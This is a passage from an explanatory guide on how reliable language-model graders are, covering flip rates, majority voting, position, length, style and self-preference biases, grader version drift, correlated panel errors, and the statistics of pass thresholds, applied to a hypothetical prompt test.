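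Two features of the design make these rates hard to apply to other tests. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and describes the study as a stress test. The software also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, and some graders favour whichever answer comes first. A grader that always did so would pick each answer about half the time and have a flip rate near 50%, even though its behaviour would be predictable. The measured flips therefore combine order effects with random variation between repeated trials, possibly at temperature zero as well. The paper uses the letter A both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, so readers can't easily separate the two effects.

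Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, avoided the order problem by always showing the answers in the same order. This September study tested four graders at temperature zero. They compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Each grader repeated all 5,000 comparisons ten times. Ayyagari also uses the term "flip rate", but for the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which gives higher numbers:

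| Ten grades of one output | Flip rate as defined above | Share of pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 fail, 1 pass | 10% | 20% |
| 7 fail, 3 pass | 30% | 47% |
| 5 fail, 5 pass | 50% | 56% |

The rate by the pair measure was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate is about 40 times the lowest. By the formula above, Gemini's 4.94% would be between 2.5% and 4.5%.

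As in the June study, all the inconsistency came from a minority of cases. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. That rate of disagreement was similar for all four graders, so the main difference between them was how many cases they graded inconsistently.

The fortyfold gap may not reflect the models alone. Ayyagari didn't prevent the service from caching, which means storing an answer and returning it when the same request comes in again. Caching would make a grader look steadier than it is, and it may have affected some models more than others. In a pilot with 80 prompts, Haiku's flip rate was about 2.9%, more than 20 times its rate in the main study. Ayyagari changed both the answers being compared and the format of the verdict between the pilot and the main study, so either change could be responsible.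 A team therefore can't assume that a model's published flip rate applies to its own rubric.

### A steady total can hide unsteady verdicts

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) examined how such flips affect a total score. GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini on 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. It judged each pair in both orders at temperature zero, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts to decide whether each prompt was a win, a loss or a tie. Three identical runs gave GPT-4.1 mini total scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100. But between any two runs, the outcome changed on an average of 21.2% of the prompts.

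The total barely moved because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only about 2% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Small movements in the total can still matter when models have close scores. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models on the leaderboard across the three runs.

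The 21.2% rate is much higher than any in the September study, and Yorke suggests several reasons. The two models were nearly equal, so many prompts were close calls. Each outcome also depended on two verdicts, either of which could change. The close calls clearly mattered, since 43.4% of prompts that were exactly tied in a separate run changed outcome, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner.

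The answer format may have mattered even more. When GPT-4.1 returned only a verdict, without writing its reasoning first, identical reruns disagreed on 2.0% to 7.0% of prompts. This fits the rounding explanation, since a one-word answer has far fewer near-ties than a page of reasoning. With Arena-Hard's usual criteria, the label-only version also called ties on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%. Yorke had no human labels to show which version was right, so the steadier verdicts aren't necessarily better. The cancellation team still has good reason to keep the explanation, and it can handle the extra variation by grading each output more than once.

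### Telling a change of wording from a change of luck

Rewording a grader's instructions can change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan wrote a second set of instructions meant to be equivalent to the first and tried it on ten questions with both graders. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 tests. However, the new version also added step-by-step instructions, and on the closest questions, repeating the original 20 trials might also have changed the majority.

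Yorke compared each change of wording with plain reruns to separate its effect from random variation. When the instructions were changed to put accuracy ahead of other qualities, outcomes changed on 26.9% of prompts. But reruns of the old and new versions with no change in wording disagreed on about 20%, so the new wording accounted for only 6.7 percentage points. Adding a line that described the task as coding assistance accounted for 3.8 points, mostly on mathematics prompts, where the description was wrong. Its effect on coding prompts was too small to distinguish from noise.

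The cancellation team should make the same comparison whenever it edits its rubric, by also rerunning the old rubric on the same saved replies. If eight of the 50 verdicts change after the edit and six change when the old rubric is rerun, most of the eight changes are probably due to chance.

### Pass/fail labels and scores

Most of these results come from comparisons between two answers, while the cancellation test grades one reply at a time. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested both kinds of grading, along with scores from 1 to 5. They ran three open models three times each with the same instructions and measured how well each model agreed with itself, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

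alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The correction for chance matters when one verdict is much more common than the other. If a grader passes 95% of replies at random, two runs will agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), even though the verdicts don't depend on what the replies say.

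The task most like the cancellation test was a yes/no label for whether a summary was consistent with an article. On this task, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum for good agreement. All three models did worse when choosing between two conversations, where alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Even Qwen3, the steadiest, gave the same answer in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. When scoring summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly steady on coherence and on how well the summary matched its source, but all three models were unsteady on fluency.

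Yagubyan also measured how much scores vary when GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score the same answer repeatedly from 1 to 10. The typical spread was about 0.6 points, so any single score has a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points. If the cancellation team set the pass threshold for a case at 8 out of 10, a reply with an average score of 8.2 would sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

All the models in these studies are older than the ones a team would choose today, so the exact rates are out of date. A team can measure its own grader's flip rate by saving its 50 replies and grading each one several times with caching turned off. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, but five leave a lot of uncertainty about any one reply. A reply that fails all five could still have up to about a 45% chance of passing the next time.

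### When a majority vote helps

The obvious remedy is to grade each reply several times and take the most common verdict. How well this works depends on how evenly the grader is split. Suppose the grader gives its more likely verdict with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. With three votes, that verdict wins if it comes up three times or exactly twice:

chance of winning = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

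For p = 0.95 this is 0.857 + 0.135, or about 99%. For p = 0.6 it is 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%, only slightly better than a single vote. The same method works for larger numbers of votes.

| Chance of the more likely verdict on one run | 3 votes | 11 votes | 51 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

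Three votes remove nearly all the noise from a clear case. On a case with a 60/40 split, even 51 votes give the less likely verdict about 7% of the time. When the split is exactly even, more votes don't help because neither verdict is more likely.

Yagubyan found the same pattern by drawing smaller samples from the 50 trials. On average, a majority of 11 votes matched the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. For the steadier half of the tasks, three votes were enough. For the other half, 15 votes matched only 90% of the time, and even 50 didn't reach 95%. Using 11 votes for every task would therefore waste votes on the steadier half and still be too few for the rest.

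Voting can also improve accuracy. In the summary test by Haldar and Hockenmaier, the human labels provided a correct answer for each case. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. (For the cancellation grader it would be 87.5%.)

| Grader | Average single run | Majority of three | One run without random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
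| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off random sampling didn't seem to help the graders that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested. They conclude that it made the graders worse, but the drop was less than one percentage point for each model, no larger than the usual variation between runs. Taking a majority vote over repeated grades improved all three graders by one to three points. A vote can only help if the grades vary, so a team that plans to use one should keep the temperature above zero.

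Eleven votes on each of the 50 replies would take 550 grades. The team could use fewer by grading every reply three times and adding votes only where the three disagree. For a reply with a 95/5 split, the three votes agree about 86% of the time, so most clear cases need no more votes. But for a reply with a 60/40 split, they also agree 28% of the time, so some borderline replies would get no extra votes. The team should record the split as well as the winning grade, because a six-to-five result is still borderline.

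A majority vote only makes the grader's usual verdict more consistent, whether or not it is right. Suppose the grader misses the invented step "enter your password again" and passes the reply on 80% of runs. A single grade would catch the mistake one time in five, but a majority vote over 11 runs would catch it only about one time in 86.

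## Errors that repeating the grade does not remove

A grader that passes every reply has a flip rate of zero, so grading the same replies a hundred times would not reveal its errors. It passes all the good replies and all the bad ones, including any that invent a refund policy, so its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0. To find the errors, the team has to compare the verdicts with independent judgments, normally those of careful people.

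*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured consistency and correctness separately for two small open models as graders, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-2, a tiny model with 124 million parameters, gave three answers to each of 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each grader scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

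| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount above the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the grader's scores rose and fell exactly in step with people's, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so disagreement among them can't explain the low figures. Llama was the more consistent of the two graders but the less accurate, and its correlation with the human scores on the mathematics questions was only 0.026.

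Both graders are far weaker than the models a team would choose today. If most of GPT-2's answers were bad, the narrow range of quality would also have lowered the correlations. But a narrow range wouldn't explain why Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, recommend first checking whether a grader's scores stay stable under trivial changes to its prompt, such as a typo or an extra line break. If the scores are stable, they then compare them with people's scores. This comparison can distinguish a grader that is too strict or too lenient overall from one whose scores show bigger or smaller differences in quality than people's do.

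### How the two error rates determine the observed pass rate

A passing verdict can arise in two ways: the grader correctly passes a good reply or wrongly passes a bad one. The share of replies that are good and pass is the sensitivity times the true pass rate. The bad replies make up the rest, 1 minus the true pass rate, and the grader passes 1 minus the specificity of them. Adding the two shares gives

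observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Suppose the cancellation team's grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 (both figures are invented). If the true pass rate is 0.90, the expected pass rate from the grader is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.875. A prompt that produces only good replies would have an expected pass rate of 0.95, because the grader wrongly fails one good reply in 20.

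| True pass rate | Good replies that pass, as a share of all replies | Bad replies that pass, as a share of all replies | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 76% | 4% | 80% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 2% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 95% |

These are averages over many runs. With this grader, the observed rate is too high for prompts whose true rate is below 80% and too low for prompts above it. The differences between prompts also shrink, so an edit that raises the true rate by 10 percentage points raises the observed rate by only 7.5 points. Adding more cases doesn't correct either problem. If the true rate is 90%, more cases only bring the observed rate closer to 87.5%. For the grader that passes everything, the formula gives 100% for every prompt.

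A team that has measured its grader's error rates can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true rate. But those error rates hold only for the kind of replies and the version of the grader that the team tested. A grader may miss more faults in long replies, or in text from a related model.

### Preference for a position

The order of two answers can influence which one a grader chooses. In the cancellation test, the grader judges one reply at a time, so order matters only when the team compares replies from two prompt versions side by side.

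*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models from nine providers, showing each pair of answers in both orders. A grader with no position preference should choose the first answer half the time. On the MT-Bench questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from half and Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points away. The gap was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were also among the most repeatable graders, scoring 0.988 and 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical results every time. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4, so the gaps may differ when it is on.

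Older open models can do much worse. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) covers graders from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons overall and in 78.8% for Gemma. Chance alone can't produce rates this high. If a grader picks a particular answer with probability p in either order, and the two verdicts are independent, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

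By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position preference in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the test used two identical answers and allowed ties. A tie is the obvious verdict on identical answers, so the test probably understates the preference on answers that are merely similar.

The cause of position preference isn't well understood, but the usual remedy doesn't depend on knowing it. The team grades each pair in both orders, declares a winner only if both verdicts agree, and otherwise counts the pair as a tie. This cancels a pure preference for one position but doubles the number of grades. Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards any real difference between the answers in a tied pair. With Gemma 2, almost four in five comparisons would end in ties.

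### Preference for length

Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between answer length and verdict. The correlation between the difference in length and the choice of winner was below 0.011 for all 21 graders. Soumik, however, found strong length preferences in some of the same models. Soumik's test used 50 pairs, each containing an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, which an unbiased grader should have called a tie. Soumik measured the preference as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

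| Grader | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Soumik writes in one passage that all five graders preferred the shorter answer, but this conflicts with these figures and the rest of the paper. When Soumik cut real content from the end of answers, all five graders chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. They could therefore recognise missing content, and the preferences in the table concern padding.

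The two results may be compatible, because length may influence a grader mainly when the answers differ in little else. Soumik tried to keep the content equal, while Norman and colleagues used ordinary chatbot answers, which usually differ in quality as well as length. *AudioJudge* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that grade speech. These models favoured the longer of two equally rated spoken answers, but this hardly affected the ranking of the systems being compared, partly because such pairs were a minority.

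The preference for longer responses also depends on the model. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four graders favoured longer responses and the fourth, Skywork, did not, possibly because of differences in training. Length doesn't explain every disagreement with people. When Tiwari controlled for length statistically, the graders' correlations with the human scores changed by no more than 0.024.

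The cancellation rubric already includes an instruction to ignore length, but the team should check whether it works. The team could take ten good and ten bad replies from its saved set, add a few polite sentences with no information about the service to each, and have the grader grade both versions several times. If more of the bad replies pass after padding, the grader's specificity is lower for long replies.

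### Preference for a style

The largest preference in Soumik's tests was for formatting. Each pair presented the same content once in plain prose and once in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

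Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every grader except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs and only two people, the size of the gap is uncertain. The test didn't cover confident wording, which people often suspect influences graders in the same way. The cancellation team could test that by writing a hesitant and a confident version of each reply.

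Soumik also tested how much several remedies improved agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. The best remedy combined written reasoning, scores for five criteria, and grading in both orders. It raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. Even the best combination of model and method agreed with people only 71% of the time. None of the remedies removed the formatting from the replies, but a team can do so with a few lines of code that convert every reply to plain text before grading, if formatting isn't part of what it wants to test.

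Outputs may also contain text that sways the grader.

### Preference for a model's own text

Teams often use the same model to write replies and to grade them. The grader may score its own text too highly, or text from models in the same family. This self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve their high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing the grader's scores for its own answers with independent judgments of the same answers.

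The closest study to the cancellation test is *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), in which twelve models graded their own and each other's outputs pass or fail on individual criteria. For many criteria, such as "no commas" or a test that a piece of code must pass, a program could determine the correct verdict. The researchers measured how often each grader passed outputs that failed a criterion. They then divided the grader's rate for its own outputs by its rate for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

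| Grader | Writing instructions | Code tests | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

The ratios vary so much that no model in the table favours itself on every task by a clear margin. GPT-5's 1.47 has an error range from 0.48 to 2.53, so it could be due to chance. GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97% correct overall, so it rarely passed other models' faulty code, and dividing by that small number helps explain its ratio of 20 on code. The medical criteria had no objectively correct verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models, including every grader in the table except GPT-5. That probably hides some of the other graders' self-preference.

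A good model's mistakes may also be harder for any grader to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups. They conclude that difficulty doesn't explain the effect. For GPT-OSS 120B, however, the ratio fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 in the most difficult group, so difficulty seems to explain much of that model's effect.

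Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for difficulty more directly. A model that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one may be favoring its own work, or it may not know the answer. To separate the two, the researchers replaced its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted self-preference only when the model preferred its own wrong answer more strongly than the other model's.

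On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after controlling for how models graded other models' wrong answers, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

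Another study, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), found no self-preference after controlling for quality. Ten models scored selections that they and other models had made. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own selections the most in the raw scores, but nearly every other grader also ranked them among the best. No positive effect remained after the researchers controlled for quality and left out two graders that barely distinguished good selections from bad. A second analysis with all ten graders also found no significant effect, although the graders differed a good deal from each other.

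Awuni and colleagues, however, found that graders favored related models in all four families they tested. They compared how different graders treated the same family's answers, so the quality of those answers couldn't distort the result. For example, a Qwen grader's support for Qwen answers was 7.6 percentage points higher than the other three graders' average. The gap ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

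Graders may prefer related models' answers because the text is more familiar to them. In the same experiment, the grader assigned tokens in a related model's answer about twice the probability, on average, of tokens in an unrelated model's. Accounting for this difference removed 61% of the measured preference, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. Pombal and colleagues found that the preference was only weakly linked to how predictable the text was, and more strongly linked to the grader's ability to recognise its own outputs.

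The evidence suggests that self-preference is real in some models but much smaller than early, uncontrolled measurements implied. Choosing a grader from another model family is an easy precaution. Asking the grader to reason before grading is less dependable, since Roytburg and colleagues found it reduced the preference in some models and increased it in others.

For a prompt that already works fairly well, self-preference has little effect on the pass rate. Suppose the cancellation team's grader comes from the same family as the model under test, and this multiplies its wrong passes by 1.3, from 20% to 26% of bad replies. At a true pass rate of 80%, the observed rate rises only from 80% to 81.2%. The increase would be larger for a worse prompt because the grader would have more bad replies to pass.

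### Severity

A grader can also be too strict or too lenient with every output. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) measured this with the methods that examination boards use to check human markers. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English school essays. Each model marked every essay three times.

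On the ENEM scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. The human scores came from practice websites and may not be very accurate, but the spread between the models doesn't depend on them. On the English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%. Some of that contrast comes from comparing the extremes of eleven models with only two people, but a fairer comparison still showed 8 to 15 times as much variation among the models as between the markers.

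Correlation with human scores, a common way to choose a grader, doesn't reveal this problem. If a grader takes 150 points off every essay, the correlation doesn't change. All twelve models had similar correlations with the human ENEM scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

A severe grader does serious damage where there is a pass mark. With a mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed essays that the human scores would have passed so often that they made up 56% of the whole set. Sunkavalli then corrected its average error using 100 essays with human scores. The wrong fails dropped to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. (Sunkavalli added this test, and the other tests of remedies, after the pre-registered part of the study.)

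Repeating the marks didn't remove the models' disagreement with human markers. Nine of the twelve models were consistent enough on a single mark by the study's standard, and the other three needed two. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best model was further from the human marks than two trained markers were from each other. Lowering the temperature to zero changed the average severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

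Tiwari's graders were too lenient and most of Sunkavalli's were too strict, so a team can't assume which way its own grader will be wrong. Wording can also affect the grades. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the marking instructions, the ranking of models from lenient to strict changed considerably in English but little in Portuguese.

### Spillover between criteria

ENEM essays get five separate marks for different skills. When one model gives all five in a single answer, strong or weak work in one skill can raise or lower the marks for the others. Examiners call this the halo effect. In the cancellation test, four clear steps in a reply might make the grader less likely to detect the invented refund rule that follows.

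Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between the five marks after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the marker's severity. Sunkavalli treats as unresolved whether halo is at least as strong in models as in trained people. The pre-registered comparison suggested that it was, but it compared models marking Portuguese essays with people marking English ones. On the same English essays, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human markers.

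Grading each criterion in a separate call can reduce the spillover between criteria. In a test with six cheap models, it lowered the typical remaining correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. But less spillover doesn't guarantee more accurate grades, as the RAND comparison showed.

### When the grader changes version

Severity can also change when a company replaces one version of a model with another. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same ENEM essays, and in all five the shift in severity was too large to be chance.

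| Change of grader | Change in the average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The shifts were not all in the same direction, even within the Claude Sonnet line. An essay that scored 700 with Sonnet 4.5 would get about 567 on average from Sonnet 4.6, below a pass mark of 600. Sunkavalli used the models through a hosting service, so changes to the service's software may have contributed to the shifts.

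The same thing can happen with pass/fail verdicts. Suppose the cancellation team's prompt has a true pass rate of 90% and a new version of the grader is stricter. Its sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.85, and its specificity rises from 0.80 to 0.90 (the new figures are also invented). The observed pass rate drops from 87.5% to 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 77.5%, or about five fewer passes out of 50. Although the prompt hasn't changed, the team would probably start looking for a fault in it.

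To avoid this, the team can specify a dated version of the grader if the provider offers one. But providers withdraw old versions, and Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. The team should therefore keep a fixed set of saved replies and grade them with both the old and the new version before switching.

Regrading just 20 essays would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays. A pass/fail verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000, so the cancellation team would probably need more than 20 replies. The team should also rerun the old version to see how many verdicts flip by chance.

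### Whether several different graders help

If one model makes systematic errors, the team could let several different models vote. This works well when the models make different mistakes, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong. But if they all accept "enter your password again" as a normal step, voting will not correct the error.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far models share their errors. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two models' errors. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of graders and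 r is the average correlation:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine graders, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. For five graders, the result is about 2.0, and with this correlation it stays below 2.6 however many graders are added.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of items, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points because the weaker models outvoted it. But a team can't know which model is best without human labels, so a panel may still be a sensible choice for a team that has none.

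Using models from different companies reduced the error correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for models from the same company to about 0.39. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Asking the models to reason first made their errors slightly more alike. People disagree on many of the items, but even on the easiest ones, the nine models amounted to only 2.7 independent votes.

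*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a more favourable result from online shopping, where 21 graders checked product labels. Their errors were also correlated, at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 graders were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was still more accurate than any single grader in it. Pombal and colleagues also found that a panel drawn from five model families was at least as accurate as each of its members and reduced self-preference, though it did not eliminate it.

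For the cancellation test, adding one or two good graders from other families is therefore worth trying, but a large panel would mostly repeat the same errors. Agreement among the graders is also weaker evidence of a correct grade than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous mistake would have been almost impossible. Disagreement was a useful warning, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one model dissented.

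## What these errors do to a pass threshold

A prompt test has a case threshold for a single reply and a suite threshold for the whole set. A small grading error can reverse the outcome when a score is near either threshold.

### Replies scored near the case threshold

Microsoft's *Grader*, a documentation page for a tool that tests AI agents, describes a grader that scores replies from 1 to 5 by default. The software converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, and the default pass threshold for a case is 0.5. The page equates 0.5 with about 3 out of 5, which implies that the lowest score, 1, becomes 0. But its sample results convert 4.2 out of 5 to 0.84, which is 4.2 divided by 5. A reply that scores 2.8 would fail under the first conversion (0.45) and pass under the second (0.56), so a team should find out which one its software uses.

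Even with a clear threshold, random variation between grades can change whether a reply close to it passes. Suppose the cancellation team's grader has the spread of about 0.6 points that Yagubyan measured on a 10-point scale, its scores follow a bell curve, and the case threshold is 8.

| Average score of the reply | Chance that a single grade passes it |
|---|---|
| 9.5 | 99% |
| 8.5 | 80% |
| 8.2 | 63% |
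| 8.0 | 50% |
| 7.5 | 20% |
| 6.5 | 1% |

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, saw verdicts change in this way at a larger scale. They used language models to write English questions for schools, and a commercial grader scored each question from 0 to 1, with more than 0.85 needed to pass. For 2,778 questions, they had two or three scores from the same version of the grader. The average spread in scores was small, at most 0.009, yet the verdict changed for 6.2% of multiple-choice questions, 2.6% of questions with several right answers and 6.6% of fill-in-the-blank questions. Some of these questions probably scored close to 0.85, while others may have had an unusually large jump in score.

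Regrading a batch of questions changed its pass rate by 1.8 percentage points on average. In one batch of 50, the rate changed by 8 points, or four questions. In the cancellation test, that would be the difference between 47 passes and 43. The regraded batches weren't a random sample, since more than half had produced errors the first time.

Where the threshold is set also affects how often the grader's pass or fail is correct. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had built each answer from a random selection of those points, so the correct verdicts were known. The average answer contained about 5.5 points.

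| Points needed to pass | Correct pass/fail verdicts |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% |
| 5 | 92.8% |
| 6 | 90.0% |
| 7 | 91.7% |

The grader made the same mistakes in every row. It did worst with a pass mark of 6, close to the average score, because many answers were then only one point away from the opposite verdict. The differences are small and the answers covered few questions, so chance could explain some of the pattern.

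The table also leaves out 30 answers for which the software couldn't read the grader's output. When Zhu counted these as errors, accuracy at a pass mark of 5 fell from 92.8% to 79.5%.

A team that uses scores can plot them before it sets the case threshold. If most replies score either above 9 or below 6, few will pass or fail a threshold of 7.5 by chance. If many replies score between 7 and 8, the team should grade those several times or read them. A pass/fail grader has the same problem with borderline replies, but the team can identify them only by repeating the grading.

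### The chance of reaching 45 out of 50

Suppose each of the 50 replies has the same chance p of getting a pass from the grader, and no reply's result affects another's. The binomial distribution then gives the chance of exactly k passes:

chance of k passes = (number of ways to choose k replies from 50) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

The chance that the team accepts the prompt is the sum of the results for k = 45 through 50. It is about 0.22 if p is 0.85, 0.62 if p is 0.90, and 0.96 if p is 0.95. So a prompt whose long-run observed pass rate is exactly the required 90% fails the test about 38% of the time, and a prompt five points below the standard passes about 22% of the time.

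The grader's errors change p itself. With the invented sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80, a true pass rate of 90% produces an average observed rate of 87.5%. The table compares this grader with a perfect one.

| True pass rate | Observed rate with the example grader | Chance of release, perfect grader | Chance of release, example grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| 85% | 83.75% | 22% | 16% |
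| 90% | 87.5% | 62% | 39% |
| 95% | 91.25% | 96% | 73% |
| 100% | 95% | 100% | 96% |

This grader makes the test stricter than the team intended. A prompt that really meets the 90% standard gets released only 39% of the time, and one at 95% fails more than a quarter of its tests.

A team that misses the threshold may run the test again. If the observed rate averages 85% over many runs and the team generates new replies each time, each run has a 22% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of three runs passes is 1 − 0.78³, or about 52.5%. The team should therefore decide in advance how many runs to do and count all of them.

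There is no agreed standard for setting the suite threshold. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe acceptable failure rates as judgments that each project makes for itself. They also compare tests of AI agents to "flaky" software tests, which can pass one day and fail the next although nobody has changed the program.

One way to avoid false alarms is to set the threshold well below normal performance. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) sets it at 80% for a system that normally succeeded on 92–95% of tasks, and reports no unnecessary rollbacks in 38 runs. But a wide margin also lets real declines through. On a 50-case test with a threshold of 40, a prompt whose observed rate had slipped to 85% would still be accepted 88% of the time. The same system requires 95% on safety tests, where its designers wanted to tolerate almost no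 failures.

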